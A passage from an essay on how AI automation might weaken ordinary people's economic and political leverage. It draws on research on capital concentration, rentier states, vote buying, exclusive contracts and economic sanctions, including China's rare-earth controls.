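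Workers might lose their bargaining power suddenly. If computing power is the scarce factor, Restrepo expects workers to move out of automated tasks slowly and total wages to grow. If instead each new method comes into use as soon as someone discovers it, wages jump up and down. People whose work machines can't yet do might earn large premiums and then suddenly lose them, so their leverage could be greatest shortly before it disappears.

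### Who owns the machines?

If most income goes to computing power and robots, it matters who owns them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, it earned less and workers earned more. But robots that don't need workers to operate them would remain useful as they multiply, so nothing would hold back the concentration Piketty described.

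Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, and a cheap house doesn't help produce robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that if nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same returns. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

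Poor countries could lose leverage too. Over the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported equipment made their underused workers much more productive. Investors could build a robot factory anywhere, so a government that now attracts them with a young workforce would have much less to offer. Natural resources would help some countries, but Trammell and Patel note that these bring in only about 5% of world income.

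In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks predictions that capital will take all income rest on an extreme case. He points out that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. For labour's share to reach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on new machines to stay high enough forever to reward savers and cover the machines' loss of value. Rapid progress makes that harder, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. So capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

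If Albrecht is right, people would keep considerable leverage as a group. Suppose labour's share of income settled at 30%, and firms responded to a 10% rise in wages, relative to the cost of equipment, by using 20% more equipment per worker. In economists' standard model for such cases, output without any workers would be $0.7^2$, or 49%, of its normal level. A general strike would therefore cut output by about half, far more than workers' 30% share. But Albrecht's argument mostly concerns where the economy would settle and how likely it is to pass through intermediate stages. He accepts that replacing workers with machines may become much easier, and if machines could repair and build other machines, a strike could reduce output by less than half.

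In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists unstated assumptions in the essay he is discussing. One is that everyone will respect private property indefinitely, however much of it one person holds. Anyone who hopes to live off a few shares must assume this too. Property rights have depended on courts and police, and whoever directs automated police could ignore a small shareholder more easily than a large one.

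### Why rulers gave people the vote

If people kept the vote, they might not need leverage as workers, because they could vote for a share of what the machines produced. Whether they could keep it depends partly on why they got it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, and with it the power to tax the rich, because the elites feared revolution and could not otherwise make a believable promise to share their wealth in future.

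In their model the poor can threaten a revolt only at certain times, perhaps in a recession or after a war. The elite can then offer money, but everyone knows the payments may stop when the danger passes. Suppose a revolt would be worth 60 to the poor over twenty years, and the elite can hand over at most 10 a year. If the poor will be able to revolt in half of the next nineteen years, they can expect 10 now and 95 later, so they accept. If they will be able to revolt in only one year in ten, they can expect 10 now and 19 later, so they are better off revolting. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because they can then set taxes in quiet years too, and even 5 a year for twenty years would be worth 100 to them.

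People who can always threaten revolt can win regular payments without getting the vote, while those who can threaten it only occasionally can win the vote itself. Lord Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he was reforming to prevent the need for revolution. The theory doesn't fit every case. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in the British elite wanted a wider franchise because it would push politicians to spend on public services instead of favours. But if unrest was even part of the reason for reform, a population that could never revolt would have had less leverage to win the vote.

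In the model's terms, people who expect automation to end their leverage soon are in the same position as those who can rarely revolt. Temporary payments won't protect them, so they need concessions that will outlast their leverage. The 2000 model assumes that the vote lasts, but in later work Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite take it back by a coup. Automation could also make a coup easier, since the plotters would need fewer soldiers to cooperate.

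Trammell and Patel believe democracy could survive even if human labour is no longer needed. They say power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, so people might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. This argument about bargaining is sound, but it makes political rights depend on widespread access to dangerous technology. It is also hard to reconcile with their own warning, shared by Kulveit and colleagues, that a state with a robotic army could put down revolts much more easily.

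### What oil states can tell us

Some governments already get much of their income from oil or minerals instead of from taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states, using data from 1971 to 1997, and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere, after he accounted for income and other differences. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments could keep taxes low and spending high, they could pay for larger security forces, and their people were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers elsewhere had organised.

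Comparing countries with each other can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so oil can't be the only reason it isn't one now. In *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) used long historical datasets to compare countries with their own pasts. They found no link between growing dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy or less complete transitions to it. Some tests in the version published in 2011 suggested that growing dependence benefited democracy.

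Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long datasets obscured a change in who received oil profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments took over the industry and the money began to reach rulers. When they allowed for this change, Andersen and Ross found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s.

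Both findings could be right. Together, they suggest that oil money helps an autocrat stay in power if he collects it, while the evidence that it brings down established democracies is much weaker. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that fits this reading. In it, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

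Whether ordinary people get any of the money also varies a lot. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea reduced infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Oman's ruler had reason to fear revolt even though he didn't need his subjects' taxes.

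Like AI, oil takes a lot of capital to exploit, is controlled by a few organisations, and can fund a government that has little need for its citizens' work. But even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and Drago and Laine expect AI to replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers like Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries. The intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse in these respects.

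Other differences make the comparison with oil less gloomy, or at least less clear. AI that produced food and medicine cheaply would make it less expensive to keep everyone comfortable, whereas oil doesn't make a doctor's time cheaper. Private companies own most advanced AI, so the closest parallel may be the oil industry before the 1970s, when the profits went to foreign companies. A government in that position would have to tax companies that could move their data centres elsewhere, which might give those companies leverage over the government. That would be a different problem from a dictator who no longer needs taxpayers.

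Norway is good evidence that a population with strong institutions can keep control of a huge windfall. Oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press decades before it found oil. But its government also still needs Norwegians to work. They run the economy that provides most of the other 70% of its revenue, and they staff its army and police. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show whether strong institutions could keep control of such wealth if the government didn't need its citizens for anything.

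### What people would still have

Most people in democracies have votes and legal rights, and some own property. They would lose these only if someone took them away or made them worthless, and institutions are slow to change, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. People could also use them now, while their work is still needed, to write rules for later. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because a government could tax machine owners heavily without worrying about discouraging hard work.

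Ball argues that people can lose power even while they continue to vote. A legislature that depends on a company's systems for advice, revenue and policing might be unable to safely pass many laws against that company. This is plausible, but it happens gradually. Voters who could still replace the people directing the army and the tax office would have a lot of power even if none of them had a job. The danger is greater if whoever controls the AI can replace soldiers and officials before voters have decided who commands the replacements.

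Shares and land protect people's bargaining position less than votes do. Dividends can replace wages, but a person with ten shares can't put pressure on a company by refusing to invest. Owners of small plots also have little leverage unless someone needs land in that location. Schemes to spread ownership could protect people's incomes, but they would protect people's leverage only if the new owners also had some control.

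People may also prefer humans to do some jobs. Parents, for example, will probably want human teachers however good the software gets. Drago and Laine grant this, but reply that this demand won't help teachers if the government has no reason to fund schools and parents have no money to pay for them. Restrepo is more hopeful about such jobs and thinks that a large part of today's work might never be automated. However, he expects that the economy can grow without this work, so its pay could not rise above the cost of replacing it with machines. Such workers would also have little political leverage, because a strike by all the world's musicians, for instance, would make life worse without bringing down a government.

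None of this has happened yet on a large scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This may be an early sign of a larger change, but nearly all employers still need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income has stayed around 60% for over a century.

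Employment figures could also miss part of the change, since the nurse's bargaining position weakened before the hospital replaced anyone. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If the share from taxes on AI companies and their customers rose closer to the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would have much less to lose from people stopping work.

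## How could one owner prevail over many who would do better by refusing together?

The region's legislature can refuse the firm on behalf of two million people. But it decides by voting, and the firm can approach its members one at a time. An owner who deals with many people separately can sometimes get all of them to accept terms that each one would reject if the decision were theirs alone.

### Buying a vote for almost nothing

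Suppose three legislators will decide on the repeal by majority vote, and each would lose 10 if it passed. The firm promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that decides the outcome and 1 for a yes vote that doesn't. Each legislator's result depends on how the other two vote.

| Other yes votes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| Two | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

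Voting yes leaves her 1 better off in every row, so she votes yes whatever she expects the others to do. They reason the same way, and the repeal passes with three votes. Two would have been enough, so nobody's vote was decisive and the firm owes each legislator only 1. It pays 3 in total and causes a loss of 30. If a single legislator had decided alone, the firm would have had to pay her more than 10.

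The reasoning, from Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007), applies to a committee of any size unless the decision has to be unanimous. The token payment can be a penny. In a legislature of 101, the firm would need to make the promise to only 52 members, one more than a majority. The firm would still profit if it gained only 4 from the repeal.

But the scheme works only if the firm can see how each legislator votes and the legislators believe it would keep its promises. They might doubt this, because if one of them voted no, the firm would owe the other two 22. Dal Bó assumes they believe it, and suggests that a big company facing one legislature after another would want a reputation for paying.

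Talking beforehand doesn't help the legislators, because each would still gain 1 by breaking an agreement to vote no. Simpler bribes would cost the firm much more. If it could promise only a flat sum for a yes vote, it would have to pay two legislators slightly more than 10 each. A secret ballot would also raise the price to about 20, because the firm could base payments only on the result.

Dal Bó thinks this might help explain why political influence seems so cheap. He cites US data in which some interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. The data are weak evidence for his model, because the economists who collected them thought most political donors were not really investing.

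### Contracts that keep a rival out

Customers can harm one another in the same way when they sign contracts with a dominant seller. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives an example in which a seller has 100 customers and earns a monopoly profit of 10 from each. A rival may soon arrive, and competition would save each customer 14. The seller asks the customers to sign contracts not to buy from the rival.

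The legal scholars Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that such contracts could not be profitable. A customer who gives up 14 will want at least 14 in return, and the seller has only 10 to offer. This is correct if the rival would enter the market to serve a single customer. But if the rival needs at least 11 customers to cover its costs, 90 signatures keep it out, and one customer's refusal may make no difference.

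If the seller makes everyone the same small offer at the same time, customers may all refuse or all sign, depending on what they expect each other to do. They will refuse if they expect the others to refuse, and the rival will then enter the market. But if they expect the others to sign, they have nothing to lose by signing too, because the rival will stay out anyway.

The seller could also approach customers one by one. Paying 90 people 14 each would cost 1,260, more than its whole profit of 1,000. But if it had already paid 70 of them a total of 980, it would be willing to spend another 280 on the last 20 signatures to protect a profit of 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 know they can't gain by holding out, so they sign for nothing. The first customer can work this out too. If he refuses, the seller will still get its 90 signatures from the other 99, so he might as well sign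 for nothing, and so might everyone after him.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this analysis in 2000, showing that a seller who can offer different customers different terms can keep a rival out even if the customers coordinate well. Suppose there are three customers, and signing two is enough to exclude the rival. The seller could pay two of them slightly over 14 each and the third nothing, spending about 28 to earn 30. The two who sign benefit, and the third can't stop them. Offering all three the same terms would cost the seller about 42. In their reply, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted the improvement and stressed that exclusion is profitable only "under certain limited conditions".

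An owner can use threats instead of payments. Rasmusen and colleagues mention an American newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, that refused to print advertisements from businesses that also dealt with its rival. If the advertisers had all left together, the newspaper would have lost its advertising income, but a shop that left alone would mostly have hurt itself.

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) gives a general theory of such cases, in which one person's contract changes what other people can get. An owner has to leave each person only what they would get by refusing alone, so

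$$\text{owner's gain} = W-(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n).$$

Here $W$ is the total gain to everyone, including the owner, and $d_i$ is person $i$'s fallback if all the others accept. If the repeal is worth 4 to the firm and costs the legislators 30, $W$ is −26. A legislator who refuses alone still loses 10, so the fallbacks add up to −30, and the firm gains 4 before its token payments. If the vote had to be unanimous, one refusal would block the repeal and every fallback would be 0. The firm would lose 26 by buying the repeal, so it wouldn't try. In Segal's theory, the people who accept worsen the alternatives of everyone who has not yet accepted, and the owner gains from this just as it would from worsening them itself, as we saw earlier.

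### What people do in experiments

Real people may not reason like this, so economists have tested exclusive contracts in the laboratory. In the basic experiment in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), one participant plays a seller who offers contracts to two others, the buyers, who do best if they both refuse. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, letting the buyers communicate made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. But when the buyers could communicate and the seller could make them different offers, exclusion became more likely, and sellers tended to divide and conquer by favouring one buyer over the other.

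This is roughly what the theory predicts. Talking helps people who only need to reassure each other, but not if one of them has already received a better deal. *An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) also found that non-binding communication reduced exclusion. Exclusion also fell when a larger share of buyers had to sign to keep the rival out, but the number of buyers made no significant difference.

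*Naked exclusion*, by Boone, Müller and Suetens, found that sellers often excluded a more efficient rival. In a later experiment by the same economists, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), sellers who approached buyers one after another succeeded more often than those who approached them all at once, but doing so cost them a lot. The more buyers received, the more likely they were to sign, which fits ordinary bargaining better than the argument about the first customer.

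These experiments are good evidence that one seller can divide a few buyers, and that talking sometimes protects them. They don't test Dal Bó's promises to decisive voters, and a laboratory group is a poor guide to what two million people would do.

### Punishing whoever moves first

Rulers can keep people divided by threatening whoever resists first. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory of the franchise we saw earlier, wrote *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004) with the economist Thierry Verdier to explain how rulers such as Mobutu in Zaire could plunder their countries for decades. In their model, people have to cooperate to remove a ruler, so somebody has to propose doing so. The ruler can then take a lot from the proposer and give it to the people whose support the proposer needs.

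In an invented example, a ruler takes 40 a year from farmers and 40 from miners. Both groups look two years ahead, so removing him would be worth 80 to each. If the farmers propose removing him, he can take 90 from them and offer it to the miners for their support, and the miners will accept because 90 is more than 80. The farmers foresee this and keep quiet. The ruler never has to punish or pay anyone, so the country looks calm.

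If both groups looked three years ahead, removing him would be worth 120 to the miners. The 90 he could take from the farmers would not be enough, so he would need another source of money. The model therefore predicts that such rulers survive more easily if they have oil revenue or foreign aid, and if their opponents are shortsighted. The paper illustrates the argument with case histories, which show that it is plausible but can't establish how often rulers stay in power this way.

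Whoever controls productive AI could have income like the ruler's oil money. The region's firm could offer a free hospital to whichever district stayed out of a boycott, and pay for it with earnings from elsewhere.

### What AI could change

Dal Bó's cheapest scheme requires someone to explain a complicated promise to every voter and check how each one voted. For a large group, this might take a large staff. AI systems could probably draft, explain and keep track of a separate deal for each of a million people at little cost. They could also make it easier to see who complied, especially if whoever controls them also runs the shops and payment systems that people use every day.

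AI could also help everyone else. A town's software could find the other towns with offers, compare the terms and propose a joint reply within minutes. The experiments suggest that this would help if the firm had to treat all the towns alike. It would do little against promises like those in the voting example, where people need agreements they can't break. Suppose each legislator deposited 10 with a trustee, who would give the money to charity if that legislator voted yes. The firm would then have to compensate all three for their deposits, raising its bill from 3 to about 33. AI might make such agreements easier to write and monitor, but someone would still have to enforce them. People would also need to trust that the AI assistant arranging them did not report to the firm.

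The experimental evidence that communication helps people refuse together comes from people exchanging messages in small groups. None of the experiments above involved AI making offers or organising resistance, so the claims that it would make offers, monitoring and coordination cheaper are reasonable guesses. It is hard to say which side would gain more. Regardless of the technology, the owner has the advantage of being able to begin as soon as it decides to, while the others must first agree among themselves.

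### How people can protect themselves

The most direct remedy is to bargain as a single party. Unions do this for workers, political parties can do it for legislators, and states can make joint threats across several trade relations. Dal Bó shows that if legislators can make binding agreements before the offers arrive, they can raise the price of influence as high as they like, provided they have enough money to back the agreements.

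A less burdensome alternative is to let the committee switch to unanimity when it comes under pressure. In the example with three legislators, the firm would have to pay about 10 if all three had to approve the switch, 20 if two had to, and 30 if any one of them could demand it. But if any member can demand unanimity, every member has a veto, and the legislature might never pass anything controversial.

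Banning discriminatory terms can make it easier to refuse together. If the firm had to promise the same payment of 1 for every yes vote, decisive or not, a legislator who expected exactly one colleague to vote yes would do better by voting no. An agreement to resist could then work, as long as one member could be trusted to vote no even when her vote wouldn't matter. For the seller with three customers, equal terms raise the cost of exclusion from 28 to 42. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that unequal offers increased exclusion among buyers who could communicate, while Boone and colleagues found an increase only when the seller could make offers secretly and one after another.

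Making offers public does not reliably help the people who receive them. Dal Bó notes that public offers give the briber even more room to manipulate a committee. In the 2007 version of their study, Landeo and Spier found that secrecy weakened the seller, perhaps because a buyer with a poor offer couldn't see that the other had a good one, and so had less reason to give up. In Boone and colleagues' experiment, secrecy seems to have helped sellers, perhaps because they could approach buyers in turn. Telling courts and voters about an offer has a different effect, since they can punish people for making or taking it.

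Publishing how legislators vote has a similar drawback, because it can make them cheaper to bribe. If each legislator would lose support worth 3 by voting for the repeal, Dal Bó's formula implies that the firm would have to pay about 9 when votes are public and 26 when they are secret. Public votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones only if each legislator would lose support worth at least 20, twice what each would lose from the repeal itself. Public votes do let voters remove the particular members who took bribes. However, a firm that runs clinics could promise the legislators' districts better clinics instead of paying the legislators, and their voters might then thank them for the repeal.

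Vincent and colleagues want producers of information to bargain with AI companies as groups. These companies collect much of their data through billions of exchanges with individuals, each too small to be worth negotiating. A photographer who withholds 500 pictures from a developer with billions of them loses a fee without affecting the developer. Under the proposal, trusted organisations would hold each group's information and negotiate how developers may use it, what they must report and what they will pay.

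Competition law is a serious obstacle, because courts might treat a joint refusal to sell as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such groups lawful, though they concede that collective action by workers could create an unhealthy "labor cartel". They also want producers to stop developers from training on information without negotiating. A group has little leverage if the developer can copy its work or buy something similar from people outside it.

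This position paper argues for the scheme but does not test it. The scheme also assumes that developers will keep needing new information from people. If AI systems learned to do their own research and reporting, a refusal by journalists and scientists would harm developers less each year.

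## When does a threat to withhold goods work?

A threat to withhold goods can fail even when losing them would badly hurt the target. Suppose a company sells a country most of its fertiliser and warns that it will stop unless the government exempts it from a tax. The country would lose 30 by going without the fertiliser and only 10 by granting the exemption. The government may still refuse if it doubts that the company would really stop, or that it would keep delivering once it had the exemption.

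### What the target has to expect

Let $L$ be the target's loss from a cutoff and $c$ the cost of doing what the supplier asks. The target expects a cutoff with probability $p$ if it refuses and probability $q$ if it complies. Refusing costs it $pL$ on average and complying costs $c+qL$, so it does better to comply if

$$c < (p-q)L.$$

$L$ is large only if the target needs the good and can't replace it in time. Even a country whose farms depend on fertiliser has little to lose if it has eight months' supply in storage and another supplier can deliver in six months.

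The target must also believe that complying makes a cutoff less likely. If the government thinks a cutoff is 80% likely after a refusal and 10% likely after it complies, it should be willing to give up as much as 21. The exemption requires less than that, so it complies. If it suspects that the company will probably stop supplying it anyway, it might put $q$, the chance of a cutoff after it complies, at 60%. Then it should give up no more than 6, so it refuses. A supplier that breaks its promises therefore loses leverage even if everyone believes its threats.

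Suppose cutting off supply would cost the company 20 a year in lost sales. Once the government has refused the company's demand, the company can avoid that loss by continuing to sell, and the government knows it. The company might still cut off supply for the sake of its reputation. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) points out that a country which threatens many others can gain by carrying out one threat, because the rest will then take its threats more seriously. But that reputation would have to be worth more than 20 a year to the company, so the government has good reason to doubt the threat.

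Now suppose that AI systems run the company's factories and can also make most of what its owners want. They no longer need much of the money from fertiliser, and losing this customer costs them only 2. A modest gain in reputation is enough to make the cutoff worthwhile, and so is a small chance that the government will give in after a week. Automation has made the threat credible without making the country any more dependent than before. (If the owners still needed the country's land or electricity, stopping might cost them a lot more than 2.)

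### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's pressure on its neighbours in mind. He argued that trade strengthens a country through a "supply effect", by bringing in goods it can use or stockpile, and an "influence effect", by making other countries afraid of losing the trade.

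The influence effect grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how painful it would be for the partner to adjust if the trade stopped. In 1938 Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and provided 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria took 1.1% of Germany's exports and provided 1.5% of its imports. Ending this trade would have devastated Bulgaria, but most Germans would hardly have noticed. Hirschman added that trade creates allies inside the weaker country, because exporters who depend on a big customer will lobby their own government to keep that customer happy.

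R. Harrison Wagner argued in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) that unequal dependence does not by itself give anyone political influence. If two governments bargain well, the price they agree on already reflects how much each side needs the other. To get a political favour as well, the stronger side has to give up some of its economic gain, and it will do so only if both sides prefer that exchange to bargaining over money alone.

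Suppose the stronger country wants a vote at the United Nations that is worth 5 to it, and the weaker country would pay 8 to avoid casting that vote. The stronger country does better by asking for money. If the vote is worth 12 to the stronger country, it asks for the vote instead. How much the weaker country depends on the stronger one affects how much the stronger country can get in total, but not whether it prefers the money or the vote.

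This is a good correction to Hirschman, but it is less reassuring if the stronger party has little use for money. A controller whose machines make nearly everything it wants might value a payment of 8 at only 1. It would then prefer a favour it values at 5, so automation could lead it to demand political favours instead of higher prices.

### Hubs and joint threats

Bulgaria and Germany dealt with each other directly, but a country can also have leverage over others because their dealings with third parties pass through it. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that states with authority over those hubs can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

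SWIFT is the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad. The United States and its allies have used it to gather information and to cut off banks, including Iranian ones in 2012. American agencies could also gather information from the internet, because so much traffic passed through American companies, but the United States lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off. A state at the centre of a network therefore also needs the legal power and the organisations to exploit its position. In the case of SWIFT, the United States needed its allies to agree as well.

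Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea for any "actor", which could include a company. A firm whose AI ran a region's hospitals could use both effects at once. It could close an operating theatre, and it would know how many days of anaesthetic the hospitals had left. That knowledge would help it time a threat for when $L$ was high and keep its demand just small enough for the region to accept.

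A controller that supplies many different things has a further advantage. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world in which buyers receive goods before they pay and suppliers can't rely on courts. A supplier can punish a buyer that doesn't pay only by refusing to deal with it again. Suppose a country would gain 6 by defaulting on a foreign loan but lose future loans worth 4. The lender expects a default, so it doesn't lend. The same country would gain 2 by not paying for foreign machinery but lose future machinery worth 8, so the machinery maker delivers.

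A powerful state could get both suppliers to agree to stop dealing with anyone who cheats either of them. The country could then gain at most 8 by cheating and would lose 12, so the loan is safe to make. The country is better off because the joint threat lets it borrow more, and the powerful state can ask for something in return, up to roughly what the extra borrowing is worth. Clayton and colleagues use China's Belt and Road lending as an example, since a government that defaults on a Chinese loan may also put its trade with China at risk. In an extension of the model, the powerful state can also cut off anyone who rejects its terms, which is closer to the fertiliser company's threat.

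A state has to persuade or compel its banks and manufacturers to act together, but a single controller of a region's clinics, banks and farms could combine the threats with one instruction.

How much a cutoff hurts depends on how much of the target's supply the threatener controls. In their 2025 paper, Clayton and colleagues derive the target's loss, measured as a fall in the logarithm of its consumption:

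$$\text{loss}=\frac{\beta}{\sigma-1}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\Omega}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the share of the target's spending that went on the goods it can no longer buy, $\sigma$ measures how easily its producers can replace one input with another, and $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to inputs. With $\beta$ set at 0.8, consumption falls by the following amounts.

| Share of spending cut off | Harder to substitute ($\sigma=3$) | Easier to substitute ($\sigma=5$) |
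|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 24% | 13% |
| 85% | 53% | 32% |
| 95% | 70% | 45% |

The last few percentage points of control matter most. In the middle column, raising control from 50% to 85% adds less than one point of lost consumption per extra point of control, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.7 per point. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) stresses the same pattern for single inputs, where holding 95% of the supply gives much more power than holding 85%. The paper estimates that the United States and its partners often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country uses, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

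The formula assumes that the target has had time to rearrange its production and that no single input is essential. If $\sigma$ is 1 or less, losing any input stops production altogether. This case probably better describes a hospital in the first few days after its software shuts down.

### How often sanctions succeed

Past economic sanctions provide a way to check the theory. In the best-known count, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott looked at 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and classed 40 of them, about 35%, as successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted, and on the same scale for how much the sanctions had contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A case could therefore qualify even if the target gave way only in part and the sanctions helped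 but didn't decide the outcome.

In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only 5. In his view, force had settled 18, the target had not conceded in 8, 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and 3 were impossible to judge. That would lower the success rate to about 4%. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace war, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. I don't think either count is wrong, since they measure different things, but neither gives the chance that a given threat will work.

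Both counts also leave out many threats. A target that expects to give in eventually should do so before the sanctions start, to avoid the damage. The sanctions that governments impose therefore tend to be those the target was ready to endure. To address this, the political scientists Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi built a dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. It suggests that threats succeed more often than the older studies implied, and that many disputes end before sanctions begin. But it includes many minor trade disputes between friendly countries, and the success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as success.

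Some compliance never appears in any dataset because nobody made a threat. If the invented region's legislators repeal the audit law after thinking about their clinics, a researcher counting threats would find none. Measuring success also requires a baseline. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) draws on political scientist David Baldwin's view that governments almost never get full compliance, so we should compare sanctions with what would have happened without them.

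The cases do fit the theory in one respect, because they show that substitutes matter a great deal. Clayton and colleagues note that Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas lost much of their force because China and India kept buying. In the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, the United States threatened to withhold financial support while the pound was under attack. Britain had no other source of support and agreed to withdraw its troops. Most sanctions have been more like the Russian case, so the record may understate what a controller with no rivals could do.

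### China's rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In September 2010, when China mined well over 90% of the world's supply, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands. Traders soon reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within days.

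The evidence that a Chinese embargo made Japan give way is weak. China denied that there was an embargo, and it had already cut its export quotas for the whole world that summer. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong later looked at Japanese import records and did not find the uniform fall that a ban should have caused. Japan also gave way before its factories could have run short, and it had other reasons to end the quarrel.

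The price of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by the middle of 2011, then fell most of the way back. The political scientist Eugene Gholz found that the shortage eased partly because users adapted. Oil refineries managed with less lanthanum, and magnet makers learned to use less of the scarcest metals. Smugglers got around the quotas, and mines opened or expanded in Australia and the United States. Japan invested $250 million in the Australian company Lynas, and over the following decade Japan's reliance on China fell from around 90% to around 60%.

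China's second attempt was much more effective. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks, and Ford briefly stopped a Chicago factory because it was short of magnets.

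Losing access to magnets was a bigger problem for the carmakers than paying more for them. If a car costs $30,000 to make and contains $150 worth of magnets, tripling their price adds 1% to the cost, but without them the car can't be made. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about the whole AI supply chain, where many critical inputs are such a small part of the final cost that the danger is losing them, not paying more.

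Within a few months the United States had withdrawn several restrictions, including some on chip design software. China announced much broader controls in October. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China made concessions too, and the United States had made threats of its own, so we can't attribute the whole outcome to the magnet controls. Still, this is far better evidence that withholding goods can work than the fishing boat case. The 2025 controls concentrated on heavy rare earths, nearly all of which were refined in China, and on uses for which nobody had a quick replacement.

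### A private owner's decision

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to rely on it after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Citing people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals went dark, drones lost contact, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces failed. One source said Musk feared Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

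Separately, Musk has acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

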